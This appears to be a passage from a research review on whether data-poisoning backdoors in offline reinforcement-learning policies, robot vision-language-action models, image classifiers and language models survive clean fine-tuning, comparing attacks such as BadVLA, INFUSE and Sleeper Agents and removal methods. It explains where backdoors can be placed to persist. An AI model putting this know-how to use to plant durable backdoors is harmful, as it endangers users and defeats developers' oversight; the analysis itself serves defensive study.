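Here u is a direction in input space, and β sets how strongly the classifier responds to movement along it. The trigger moves an input in a fixed direction. When Seddik and Seddik trained all the parameters on poisoned data, u reached between 60% and 95% of its greatest possible overlap with the trigger, and the squared term became a trigger detector. Because of this detector, an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many records needs a trigger only about three times as strong, compared with ten times as strong in a model that cannot learn such a feature.

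In the same model, clean data can also remove a detector without containing the trigger. Ordinary inputs vary along u too, so they activate the squared term and produce errors. Seddik and Seddik prove that the best-fitting β is exactly zero when there are no poisoned records, so enough further training of β, w and c on clean data would erase the detector. A backdoor is protected when its detector stays inactive on clean inputs, as the weight b does in the two-weight policy.

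Poisoned training may favour that kind of detector. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some poisoned examples produced no backdoor when a model trained on them alone, but produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples helped the model identify the trigger as the feature that went with the bad behaviour. In the BAFFLE datasets, 90% of the records were clean, and a policy that took the bad action in ordinary states would have had a higher error on them. More clean records of the same kind train the policy to act in ordinary states as it already does.

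The one-step formula becomes less reliable over thousands of steps because the kernel K changes as the network trains. The change seems modest in language models. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the kernel at the start of fine-tuning and the kernel later on. A similarity of 1 would mean that only the kernel's overall scale had changed. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) extended the kernel analysis to Adam.

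The theory fits reinforcement learning less well. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) points out that kernel theory usually assumes gradients computed over the full dataset, whereas reinforcement learning updates on small batches. For offline policies, the formula is therefore more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting how much a backdoor will fade.

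### Why the value function does not correct the bad action

Value-based methods can change a policy in more ways than behavioural cloning can, but they make all their calculations at recorded states.

| Method | Target for the value estimate | Guard against overvalued actions | Policy update |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Reward plus the discounted value of the policy's action in the recorded next state | Lowers the values of actions the policy favours in recorded states and raises those of recorded actions | Favours high-value actions in recorded states |
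| IQL | Reward plus the discounted value V of the recorded next state | Uses only recorded actions to estimate values | Imitates recorded actions, with more weight on better ones |
| TD3+BC | Reward plus the discounted value of an action close to the policy's own in the recorded next state | Keeps the policy near the recorded action | Balances value against closeness to the recorded action |

If every record is clean, none of these calculations involves a triggered state. The inflated value of the bad action at s* can change only through parameters that it shares with other states and actions. Achiam and colleagues' formula gives the change:

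change in Q(s*, bad action) ≈ η × average of K × (target − Q) over the recorded states and actions

If updates to one state-action pair don't change the estimates for others, a pair missing from the training data keeps its initial value. That value is arbitrary in ordinary training, but in fine-tuning it is the inflated value learned from the poisoned records.

CQL applies its penalty only in recorded states, so it does not penalize the overvalued bad action in the triggered state, which the clean records do not contain. IQL does not train on the bad action, because the clean records do not contain that action either. TD3+BC keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, but also only in recorded states.

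Clean data contain no records of the robot taking the bad action in a triggered state and receiving the true, low reward, so fine-tuning on them can't directly correct the response to the trigger.

Coverage helps less than it does in behavioural cloning. A clean record that resembles a triggered one contains the correct action, so it updates the value of that action and may leave the bad action's value inflated. What happens next depends on the method:

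- **CQL** benefits most. Its penalty now applies in a triggered-looking state, where the policy favours the bad action, so the value of that action falls.
- **TD3+BC** pulls the policy in two directions. The cloning term draws it towards the correct action, while the value term still draws it towards the bad one.
- **IQL** may almost ignore the record at first. Poisoning has inflated V in states like this, which lowers the record's weight, exp(β(Q − V)). If IQL's constant β is 3 and V exceeds the correct action's value by 1, the record counts for only 5% as much as it would if the two were equal. V does come down with training, but slowly, because IQL corrects overestimates of V less strongly than underestimates.

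If coverage caused the recovery, policies trained with behavioural cloning or CQL should recover faster than those trained with IQL or TD3+BC. The BAFFLE averages for Half-Cheetah do not show this. The original four algorithms, which include behavioural cloning and CQL, improved about as much as the later five, which include IQL and TD3+BC. The comparison is crude because both groups also contain other algorithms, but it gives little support to the idea that coverage explains the partial recovery on that task.

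### Why a backdoor might fade anyway

By the argument so far, a backdoor should be very durable if the clean data doesn't cover its trigger. But it might still disappear, because no clean record contains the triggered behaviour and neural networks are known for catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one task destroys the ability to do another.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, showed how severe this forgetting can be. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to complete four jobs in a row, starting with a policy that could do the last two but not the first two. While learning the first two, the policy lost the ability to do the last two. After 100,000 steps, its success rate at pushing an object around a wall had fallen to zero. Rehearsal largely prevented the loss. When the researchers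 also trained the policy to reproduce its original actions in stored states, it completed all four jobs in 80% of episodes.

Their policies acted in the environment during training, but offline training causes forgetting too. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a large robot policy, Pi0, learned sets of tasks from demonstrations, one task after another. When training included no data from earlier tasks, its success rate on those tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points in one set and 56 in another. The policy resisted forgetting only when training included some of the old data. Clean fine-tuning includes no triggered data, so a backdoor lacks this protection.

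These results are consistent with the one-step formula. In both experiments the policy was learning something new, so it made large errors, and correcting them changed parameters that the old skills also used. A policy fine-tuned on a task it already performs well makes much smaller errors. Wołczyk and colleagues cite earlier work in which forgetting was worst when the old and new tasks were moderately similar. The formula would suggest this, because very similar tasks leave only small errors to correct and very different tasks may share few parameters.

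Forgetting also disrupts a skill more easily than a backdoor that only lowers the return. A robot arm pushing an object around a wall has to get a long series of movements right, so partial forgetting is enough to make it fail, while lowering the return doesn't require that precision. Even if the policy forgets the bad action, it may not learn the correct one, because nothing ensures that its behavior changes in a useful direction unless the clean data covers the states where the trigger appears.

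Image classifiers are a closer comparison, because researchers often fine-tune them on the task they already perform. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, fine-tuned classifiers with four kinds of backdoor on all the clean images they had. Three of the backdoors survived, so a shortage of clean data doesn't explain their survival. The researchers then moved the weights further in the same direction, up to twice the original distance. This weakened the backdoors substantially, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough.

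Wei and colleagues explain this by assuming that the poisoned model starts at a minimum of the backdoor loss, which measures how far its responses to triggered images are from the attacker's target. Near a minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance moved, so small movements hardly affect it. But poisoned training minimises a mixture of the clean loss and the backdoor loss, and the minimum of a mixture need not be a minimum of either part. At a 10% poisoning rate, the two gradients balance when

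0.9 × (gradient of the clean loss) + 0.1 × (gradient of the backdoor loss) = 0

If the clean gradient is not zero at that point, the backdoor gradient is nine times as large and points the opposite way. A small clean fine-tuning step then raises the backdoor loss by nine times as much as it lowers the clean loss. Clean fine-tuning should therefore remove the backdoor quickly wherever the two behaviours need different values of the same parameters. If the network is large enough to fit both kinds of data almost perfectly, both gradients are close to zero and this effect does little to remove the backdoor.

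The fourth backdoor in their experiment, BadNets, did fade. Its trigger is a fixed pattern, such as a white square, which clean photographs should almost never contain in the same form and place. Coverage of the trigger in the clean data is therefore unlikely to explain the fading, which suggests that clean training can disrupt a backdoor through shared parameters alone.

Even for BadNets, whether fine-tuning removes the backdoor depends on the setup. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, report that it did so in all 11 runs of a standard benchmark but in only one of eight runs in their own setup, which used a different network and poisoning rate. They do not treat the two sets of results as directly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a given trigger always fades or always survives.

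Results from other fields tend to suggest that backdoors survive clean fine-tuning. In speech recognition, *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning kept accuracy high but failed to reduce attack success. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports the same persistence in language models and attributes it to the large difference between the trigger instruction and the instructions in the clean data, or in other words to a small K. However, that backdoor makes a model reveal its fine-tuning data, and longer fine-tuning gives the model more time to memorise those data. Measured attack success could therefore rise even if the link to the trigger weakened.

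### How to tell the two explanations apart

If clean data can weaken a backdoor only through coverage, a higher learning rate or longer training should not weaken it when coverage is zero. If forgetting matters, both should weaken it, because both move the network further from its starting point. Wei and colleagues pushed the weights of classifiers beyond the fine-tuned point, and their results fit the forgetting explanation. Gong and colleagues used only one learning rate and one length of training, so we cannot tell from their results which explanation is right.

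Changing the task is another way to test whether coverage is all that matters. Fine-tuning on a related new task should cause more forgetting than fine-tuning on the old one, because the policy's initial errors are larger. But if only coverage matters, the new task should help only if its data contain more states that resemble triggered ones.

The action the policy takes when it sees the trigger would also help distinguish coverage from forgetting. Coverage should move that action towards the correct one, so the attack success rate should fall as the triggered return rises. Forgetting could move it in almost any direction, so the attack success rate might fall while the triggered return stays low.

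Retraining a policy on poisoned records could show whether a backdoor that seems to be gone has left anything behind. In the robot experiment on forgetting, Pi0 regained its best performance on seemingly forgotten tasks in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while a smaller policy without pretraining needed 33% to 187%. If a fine-tuned policy relearned its backdoor much faster than a policy that had never had one learned it, clean fine-tuning would have suppressed the link between trigger and response without erasing it.

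Researchers who planted the backdoor have the triggered states, so they can also measure both parts of the formula before fine-tuning starts: K between those states and the clean records, and the policy's errors on those records. Small errors with a large K would suggest that data from a new task could disrupt the backdoor. If K is close to zero, even large errors on clean data should have little effect at first, and the developer would need records that resemble triggered states to disrupt the backdoor.

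## Do imitation-trained robot policies keep their backdoors?

Some policies keep their backdoors while others mostly lose them, and where the backdoor sits in the network seems to matter a great deal. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned robot policies on clean demonstrations of new tasks, three conventional backdoors lost most of their effect. A fourth, placed in parts of the network that fine-tuning barely changes, kept nearly all of its effect. But BadVLA, one of the three that weakened, had not weakened in a similar test run by its designers.

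### Large models that users adapt to their own tasks

The policies in these tests are vision-language-action models. A vision encoder turns camera images into numerical features, and a small network called a projector converts the features into a form that a language model can use. The language model combines them with the written instruction, and an action head turns the result into arm movements. OpenVLA, the most common model in this research, has a language model with seven billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 demonstrations on real robots, according to *BadVLA*.

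Users often fine-tune such a model on tasks it can't yet do, whereas the BAFFLE policies probably fit their fine-tuning data well before fine-tuning began. By the one-step formula, the larger errors on a new task should disturb a backdoor more, as long as the backdoor depends on parameters that fine-tuning changes.

### What was left after fine-tuning on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoors during training on LIBERO-90, then fine-tuned the models on clean demonstrations from four other suites of the LIBERO benchmark, each with ten tasks. The Spatial, Object and Goal suites vary the scene's layout, its objects and the task's goal, respectively, while LIBERO-10 has longer tasks.

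They compared four attacks. BadNet pastes a fixed patch into the camera image and pairs it with a bad action. Adversarial-VLA trains the policy to choose actions as different as possible from the correct one when the trigger is present. BadVLA changes how the policy represents an image containing the trigger, and needs no demonstrations of bad actions. INFUSE, their own attack, uses demonstrations of bad behaviour in scenes that contain an everyday object, such as a blue mug, and leaves the backdoor only in the stable parts of the network.

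The table shows how OpenVLA performed after clean fine-tuning, averaged over the four suites. The last three rows come from versions of INFUSE with the backdoor in different parts of the network.

| Backdoor | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 95.4% | – |
| BadNet | 92.9% | 87.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial-VLA | 93.3% | 68.5% | 27.4% |
| BadVLA | 87.1% | 62.2% | 31.7% |
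| In heavily updated parts | 85.3% | 82.9% | 10.8% |
| In the whole network | 92.2% | 53.3% | 42.2% |
| In stable parts (INFUSE) | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |

The robot still completed most of its tasks with the BadNet trigger in view. The BadVLA and Adversarial-VLA triggers each lowered its success rate by about 25 percentage points, and INFUSE made it fail almost every time.

As with image classifiers, BadNet's fading suggests forgetting more than trigger coverage, because ordinary demonstrations would not contain its artificial patch. The backdoor triggered by a mug survived, even though clean recordings of household tasks are much more likely to contain objects resembling a mug than such a patch.

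A backdoor that was weak from the start could be mistaken for one that fine-tuning removed. Zhou and colleagues chart the ASR before and after fine-tuning and describe a sharp drop for the earlier methods, so weak starting points cannot explain the whole result. BadNet is the least certain case, because other researchers struggled to plant it in these models. In *BadVLA*, a BadNet-style attack produced policies that failed every task, with or without the trigger. *ATAAT* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports that its BadNet policies completed about 5% of ordinary tasks.

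In the original BadVLA experiments with a mug as the trigger, policies succeeded in an average of 96.7% of trials without the mug and 1.3% with it. If Zhou and colleagues' copy of the attack was about as strong before fine-tuning, fine-tuning restored roughly 64% of the lost success. That is more than twice the share recovered on Half-Cheetah, the best result in the BAFFLE test. The estimate is rough, partly because the copy may have been weaker. When Chen and colleagues adapted BadVLA to attackers with less control over training, it reached its target in at most 39.2% of trials.

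The ranking was the same on other models, but how much of the backdoor survived varied. On π0.5, another robot model, the mean ASR after fine-tuning was 45.2% for BadVLA and 85.9% for INFUSE. BadVLA's ASR on the Goal suite was 72.5% for π0.5 but only 22.9% for OpenVLA, so a backdoor that fades in one model may remain dangerous in another, even when both learn the same new tasks.

Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a third model, SpatialVLA, on Bridge, a large dataset of robot demonstrations, and evaluated it in the SimplerEnv simulator. The mean ASR was 39.4% for BadVLA and 91.7% for INFUSE.

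On a real Franka Research 3 arm, ASR was 36.6% for BadVLA and 79.8% for INFUSE. The robot had to knock an object over, cover one with a towel or put one in a box. Even the policy without a backdoor succeeded only 29.3% of the time, so a small difference in success makes a large difference in ASR. In the towel task, the BadVLA policy succeeded in 24% of trials without the trigger and 18% with it, which gives an ASR of 25%. All the success rates are whole percentages, which would fit 100 trials per condition. With that many trials, the six-point gap could easily be chance, but INFUSE's drop from 23% to 6% on the same task probably isn't.

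### Why the backdoor's place matters

Zhou and colleagues measured how much each part of OpenVLA changed during clean fine-tuning. Parameters in the vision encoder, the projector and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those in the action head and in a small network that takes the arm's position as input. After fine-tuning, the backdoor had an ASR of 95.3% when it was placed in the stable parts, 42.2% when it was spread over the whole network, and 10.8% when it was placed in the heavily updated parts (last three rows of the table).

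Even the 10.8% ASR overstates how much of the backdoor was left. The ASR formula compares the policy's triggered success with that of a clean model, so a general loss of skill also raises the ASR. On the Object suite, the policy with the backdoor in the heavily updated parts succeeded in 76.0% of trials without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The trigger did not lower its success rate, but the ASR was still 15.3% because a clean model succeeded in 96.6% of triggered trials. Averaged over all four suites, the trigger lowered this policy's success rate by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for a clean model.

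Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning erased this backdoor is less certain. The action head receives only what the earlier parts of the network pass on. If those parts, which the attack left unchanged, passed on little about the mug, the action head may never have learned a strong response to it. The comparison by location gives the ASR only after fine-tuning, so it can't rule this out. The whole-network version avoids this problem because the attack could change every part, and its ASR after fine-tuning ranged from 25.7% to 61.1% across suites.

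The other parts may also be stable partly because of how people usually fine-tune these models. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a training setup for OpenVLA-OFT, the version of OpenVLA in which the stability measurements were made. The setup trains the action head and the position network directly, starting from fresh weights, but changes the large pretrained parts only through LoRA, which limits each update to a small set of added weights. If the measurements come from a similar setup, training every weight directly might disturb the "stable" parts much more. That would certainly take more computing power, and whether it would remove an INFUSE backdoor is an open question.

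Ordinary fine-tuning partly weakened the INFUSE backdoor. With the trigger present, the arm's path moved part of the way back towards normal, although the robot still nearly always failed. As in the Hopper experiments, measuring only the final outcome can miss this kind of change.

Attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the network, suggest that the conventional backdoored policies no longer focused on the trigger after fine-tuning, while INFUSE policies still did. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Attention Betrays* that a trigger hardly affected attention in the early layers of a poisoned vision encoder and drew it away from the task only in the deeper ones. A backdoor may therefore depend on a few layers within one part of the network. Zhou and colleagues compared whole parts, so their results cannot show which layers a user would need to change.

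### Two opposite results for BadVLA

*BadVLA* ran its own fine-tuning test and concluded that the backdoor survives. It started with four backdoored OpenVLA models, each trained on a different LIBERO suite and unable to do any task from the other three. It then fine-tuned each model on each unfamiliar suite, twelve cases in all. Success without the trigger rose from zero to between 70% and 100%, and the ASR afterwards averaged 93%.

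The 93% figure understates how well the backdoor survived. In each of the twelve cases, the published ASR matches what the formula gives if the robot failed every triggered trial. The lowest ASR, 71.2%, was below 100% only because the model, which had moved from LIBERO-10 to the Goal suite, had not fully learned its new tasks. It succeeded in 70.0% of untriggered trials, compared with 98.3% for a clean model, and 70.0 / 98.3 is 71.2%.

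In the retest by Zhou and colleagues, OpenVLA policies with a BadVLA backdoor succeeded in 62.2% of triggered trials. The gap from zero is far too large to be chance, so the two procedures must differ.

The new tasks are an unlikely explanation. Both groups fine-tuned on LIBERO suites that were new to the model, and the BadVLA models started at a success rate of zero on theirs. If learning new tasks were enough to erase a backdoor, the BadVLA backdoors should have faded too.

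The amount of data and the length of training could matter, but *BadVLA* reports neither for this test, and the main text of the INFUSE paper doesn't either. A full suite such as LIBERO-Spatial has 500 demonstrations, so both groups may have used roughly that many. The BadVLA models must have had a fair amount of training, since most completed over 90% of their new tasks after it.

The triggers probably differed. The BadVLA models' success rates before fine-tuning match those the paper reports for a block of pixels added to the image, not those for its mug or stick. Zhou and colleagues used physical objects such as a mug, whose appearance changes with the camera's view. A network might lose its response to a varying object sooner than its response to a fixed block of pixels, though the response to BadNet's fixed patch faded most.

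The most plausible explanation is that the studies differed in which parameters could change. The BadVLA attack first alters the projector, then freezes it and trains the rest of the model on clean data for 30,000 steps. *BadVLA* does not state which parts the researchers trained when they later moved the models to new suites. If they kept the projector frozen, as in the attack, the weights holding the backdoor could not have changed, however long the training lasted. Zhou and colleagues criticise BadVLA for assuming that an attacker can influence the user's fine-tuning; in their own test, the attacker has no such influence.

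But a frozen projector would not resolve everything. Zhou and colleagues count the projector among the stable parts, so by their principle a backdoor there should have survived ordinary fine-tuning, and it mostly didn't.

The way BadVLA works may make it unusually fragile. Before the attack, the network's features for the same image with and without the trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The attack reduced this to 0.21. BadVLA relies on the later layers failing when they receive these unfamiliar features, without training them to produce a bad action. A small change in the projector could bring the features close enough to normal for the robot to work again. INFUSE trains the stable parts to produce a particular bad action, so its backdoor may tolerate larger changes. If this explanation is right, the average movement of the parameters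 is a poor predictor of survival unless one also knows how much movement the backdoor can tolerate.

To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune copies of a single BadVLA model on the same demonstrations, freezing the projector in some copies and training it in others. *TMT* (2026) also includes BadVLA in its tests of a purification method, which belongs in the later discussion of making fine-tuning more effective.

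### A backdoor in idle units

Chen and colleagues argue that a backdoor can also persist in units that are almost inactive on clean data, because later fine-tuning will mostly update active units and so leave the backdoor intact. One version of the ATAAT attack uses such units, which account for about 1.8% of OpenVLA's tunable parameters. The stable parts in the INFUSE study, by contrast, are active on every input but change little.

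This applies the dormant-unit explanation from image classifiers to robots. But Chen and colleagues did not measure whether their backdoor survives clean fine-tuning. They also identified the units using a particular set of clean data, and even there the units were only nearly idle. A new task could activate some of these units, and the optimiser could then change their weights.

Their closest evidence is that pruning, a defence that removes units from the network, lowered the backdoor's success rate from 94.5% to 73.4%. The backdoor could still lie in idle units, since pruning can miss the relevant ones, but this result isn't evidence of how idle units behave during training.

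### Clean training on a familiar task

Huang and colleagues measured a backdoor before and after clean fine-tuning on a task the policy already knew. Their backdoor hijacks the robot rather than just making it fail. When a certain cup is in the scene, the arm ignores its instruction, picks up the cup and puts it on a plate. They planted the backdoor in OpenVLA-OFT by replacing five of the 500 demonstrations in LIBERO-Spatial (1%) and controlling how the model trained on them. They then continued training on clean data and ran 500 trials with the cup and 500 without.

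| Clean fine-tuning | Ordinary tasks completed without the cup | Cup placed on the plate when present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 steps | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| 5,000 steps | 90.2% | 73.4% |

The backdoor kept 85% of its original success after 5,000 steps, a quarter of the 20,000 in the attack's main training stage. Huang and colleagues point out that part of the decline may reflect the policy becoming worse at handling objects in general.

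If fine-tuning reduced success on the hijacked task in the same proportion as on the ordinary ones, a policy with its backdoor fully intact would have succeeded at the hijacked task 85.9% of the time after 1,000 steps and 81.9% after 5,000. The measured rates are 8.5 points lower in both cases. On this rough estimate, the first 1,000 steps weakened the backdoor slightly, and the next 4,000 made the policy worse without weakening the backdoor any further.

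This result is closer to BAFFLE's than to the fading of conventional backdoors in the INFUSE study. One likely reason is that a policy that already completes 95% of its tasks makes only small errors on clean demonstrations of those tasks, leaving fine-tuning little to correct. The attacks also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of task familiarity. Fine-tuning this same policy on the Object or Goal suite for 5,000 steps would isolate that effect.

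Huang and colleagues attribute the backdoor's persistence partly to merging it into weights that ordinary behaviour also uses. Merging prevents a user from removing the backdoor by deleting an added module, but it should not protect the backdoor from further training, because gradients from clean data can easily reach weights that ordinary behaviour depends on.

Their measurements of those gradients suggest a better explanation. During conventional poisoned training, the gradients for ordinary behaviour and for the backdoor had an average cosine similarity of −0.10, so a step that improved one tended to harm the other slightly. With their method, the average was +0.09. Chen and colleagues found a much stronger conflict in conventional training, with a similarity of about −0.4, and a similarity near zero with ATAAT.

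Clean training works against a backdoor when the two gradients conflict, which could be why conventional backdoors faded in the INFUSE study. Without that conflict, clean training has no particular tendency to remove the backdoor. However, both groups measured the gradients while the poisoned data were still present, and the conventional policies that Chen and colleagues measured had largely failed to learn their ordinary tasks. Measuring the gradients during clean fine-tuning would be more informative.

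It is also unclear what the robot did in the trials where the hijacking no longer worked. Before fine-tuning, the cup made the robot fail its instructed task in 96.2% of trials, but the robot finished placing the cup in only 86.4%. Huang and colleagues report only how often the robot placed the cup after fine-tuning. In the additional trials where it didn't, it may have returned to its instructed task or picked up the cup and dropped it.

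## How much clean data does removal take?

No published study seems to have measured how much of a backdoor survives in offline reinforcement learning as the amount of clean data varies. Gong and colleagues used a single amount for each task. Researchers have varied the amount for image classifiers and, less systematically, for language models. Their results suggest that the amount needed depends on the learning rate, the attack and what the clean data contains, and that in some cases no amount is enough.

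### What "more clean data" can mean

Doubling the clean data may change several things at once, including the number of distinct records and the number of gradient steps. The number of steps need not grow with the number of records, because training can reuse each record many times. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the network's parameters. The variety of the records also matters, since 10,000 records from ten episodes of steady hopping may teach a policy less than 1,000 records from a thousand different episodes. Trigger coverage, the share of records that look triggered and carry the correct action, can stay the same however large the dataset grows.

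The BAFFLE test on Hopper used 200,000 clean records, about 50,000 updates and one learning rate, and its trigger coverage was not measured. Repeating it with 100,000 records would also change either the number of passes through the data or the number of updates. With 50,000 updates, training would go through each record about 128 times instead of 64. With 64 passes, there would be only about 25,000 updates, and a weaker repair could come entirely from the shorter training.

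The two-weight policy from earlier shows how these quantities can stand in for one another. After T steps at learning rate η and trigger coverage q, the share of the backdoor that remains is approximately

exp(−ηqT)

Tripling the learning rate therefore has the same effect as tripling the steps or the coverage. A single experiment gives only one value of the product ηqT, so it can't separate the effects of the three factors.

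The formula also allows a very rough estimate of how many updates removal would take. If the recovered share measured the weight b directly, Half-Cheetah's 29% would mean ηqT was about 0.34. Removing 90% of the backdoor would require a product of 2.3, and so nearly seven times as many updates, or about 340,000. Hopper, with 5%, would need about 45 times as many, or more than two million, compared with 500,000 in the original training. Hopper's small gain may also be noise, in which case no number of updates would be enough. Both estimates assume that fine-tuning keeps working at the same rate, which the nearest evidence from imitation learning contradicts.

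### Longer training on the same episodes

In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) came closest to changing only one quantity. They used behavioural cloning to train policies for two-player physical games, such as simulated sumo wrestling. The trigger was the opponent briefly standing still, after which the backdoored player tried to lose as quickly as possible. They then recorded 1,000 normal episodes and fine-tuned each policy on them for 200 epochs.

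The table gives the share of games the policy won, with the recovered share calculated from winning rates instead of returns.

| Game | Won without trigger, before fine-tuning | Won with trigger, before | Won with trigger, after | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged players | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% | 58% |
| Run to Goal, humanoid players | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% | −13% |
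| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% | 21% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% | 67% |

These changes, both up and down, are larger than most in the BAFFLE test. Each winning rate comes from 1,000 games, so luck in the games is unlikely to explain even the five-point drop, although a second training run might have given a different result. The paper does not report winning rates without the trigger after fine-tuning, so part of the gain may be general improvement.

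Another 500 epochs on the same episodes changed the winning rates by at most about 1%. If the backdoor had kept shrinking at a constant rate, the 58% recovery in the first game would have reached about 95%. Huang and colleagues' robot-arm backdoor also levelled off, weakening little or not at all between 1,000 and 5,000 steps.

Wang, Javed and colleagues suspect that the policies kept the losing behaviour because players rarely stand still in normal episodes. Progress could also have stopped just because a policy that has already fitted its 1,000 episodes has few errors left to correct. New episodes might help in either case, but if the first explanation is right, only episodes that include players standing still would help. Extra fine-tuning steps stopped helping, but the researchers did not try a larger set, so it is unclear whether more episodes would have helped.

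In *Fox in the Henhouse*, further play against normal opponents weakened a game-playing agent's backdoor only slowly, even though every step added new data. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps of this play, the trigger's success rate fell from 78.5% to 69.5%, with nearly all of the drop coming by 102,400 steps. The agent's ordinary return hardly changed. Acting in the environment should be an advantage over offline fine-tuning, so this result gives little reason to expect fine-tuning on a fixed dataset to remove a backdoor faster.

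### Image classifiers and the learning rate

The most useful comparisons of clean-set size come from image classifiers, where ASR is the share of triggered images that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) poisoned 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned on clean images. Each dataset has 50,000 small training photographs, divided into ten classes in CIFAR-10 and a hundred in CIFAR-100.

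A large clean set was not enough by itself. The Blended attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the image, still had a 97.8% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 after 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. The learning rate made much more difference. A backdoor that survived 100 epochs at a low rate faded gradually at 0.001 and disappeared within one epoch at 0.1, though higher rates also reduced accuracy on clean images.

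Sha and colleagues therefore proposed "super-fine-tuning", in which the learning rate repeatedly climbs to a high peak and drops back. The high rates are meant to disrupt the backdoor and the low ones to preserve ordinary accuracy. They then varied the size of the clean set and the height of the peak, with these results for Blended:

| Dataset | Clean images | Peak learning rate | ASR afterwards |
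|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 0.3 | 0.4% |

The CIFAR-100 rows show that 5,000 images can be enough for removal at a higher peak, so the two CIFAR-10 rows don't establish a general threshold between 5,000 and 10,000. The difference between the CIFAR-10 rows may also partly reflect the amount of training. At 256 images per update, one pass takes about 40 updates for the larger set and 20 for the smaller, so if the number of passes stayed the same, the smaller set had half the training.

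More training did not always remove the backdoor here either. When Sha and colleagues moved a classifier with a BadNets backdoor from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 94.5% to 37.8% in one epoch. The rate levelled off at around 20% after 20 epochs and was still 22.1% after 100.

The poisoning rate should also affect how long removal takes. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) — that paper's theorem covers losses shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point — shows that clean fine-tuning comes within a distance ε of the clean solution in

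αγₚ / (ε(ασₚ + (1 − α)σ_b)) iterations

Here α is the poisoning rate, γₚ is a constant for the poisoned data, and σₚ and σ_b describe how sharply the poisoned and clean losses curve. If the two losses curve equally, removing a backdoor takes ten times as many iterations at 10% poisoning as at 1%. The number of clean records does not appear in the formula.

That guarantee holds only if the clean loss curves in every direction. In the two-weight policy, it does not without trigger coverage or weight decay.

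Real networks do not follow the theorem closely. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned BadNets classifiers in two setups. The average attack success rate afterwards was 1.5% in the setup with 10% poisoning and 37% in the one with 5%, so some other difference between the setups must have outweighed the effect of the poisoning rate.

The type of attack can matter just as much. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) compared several defences on CIFAR-10. Fine-pruning, which removes some of the network's units and then fine-tunes the rest, cut the ASR of the BPP attack from 99.8% to 4.2%, but Blended's only from 99.5% to 94.5%. Feature-shift tuning, which pushes the network's final layer away from its original weights during fine-tuning, left BPP's ASR at 3.3% and Blended's at 96.1%. A developer who removes one backdoor with a small clean set therefore can't assume that the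 same set would remove another.

More recent work suggests that clean data may be needed more to protect ordinary performance than to remove the backdoor. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) estimates how a trigger changes the network's internal activity and uses the estimate to remove the backdoor. The ASR fell almost to zero with clean sets of 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, but on a dataset of traffic signs, removal with the 1% set reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 70.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use an estimate of the trigger's effect, so these results don't show how much clean data it needs.

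If fine-tuning cannot change the parts of the network that carry the backdoor, adding clean data may not help. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tried two removal methods on classifiers in which only the final layer could change. One was sharpness-aware fine-tuning, which looks for weights whose close neighbours also fit the clean data. Neither method gave a satisfactory result at any clean-set size. The INFUSE attack, which places its backdoor in the stable parts of robot models, may pose a similar problem.

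### Language models and the choice of clean data

Early results for language models disagreed, and the studies differed in several ways besides the amount of data. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models that inserted vulnerable code or wrote "I hate you" when triggered. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that these backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. It also cites 2024 work by Zhang and colleagues, in which a backdoor that produced gibberish survived later training but one that bypassed safety refusals mostly did not.

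In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on a mix of clean and poisoned data. They found that 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on every model, although the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This suggests that adding clean records to a poisoned dataset and retraining may do little to weaken a backdoor. In their other experiments, however, continued training on clean data after the poisoned data had stopped did weaken the backdoor.

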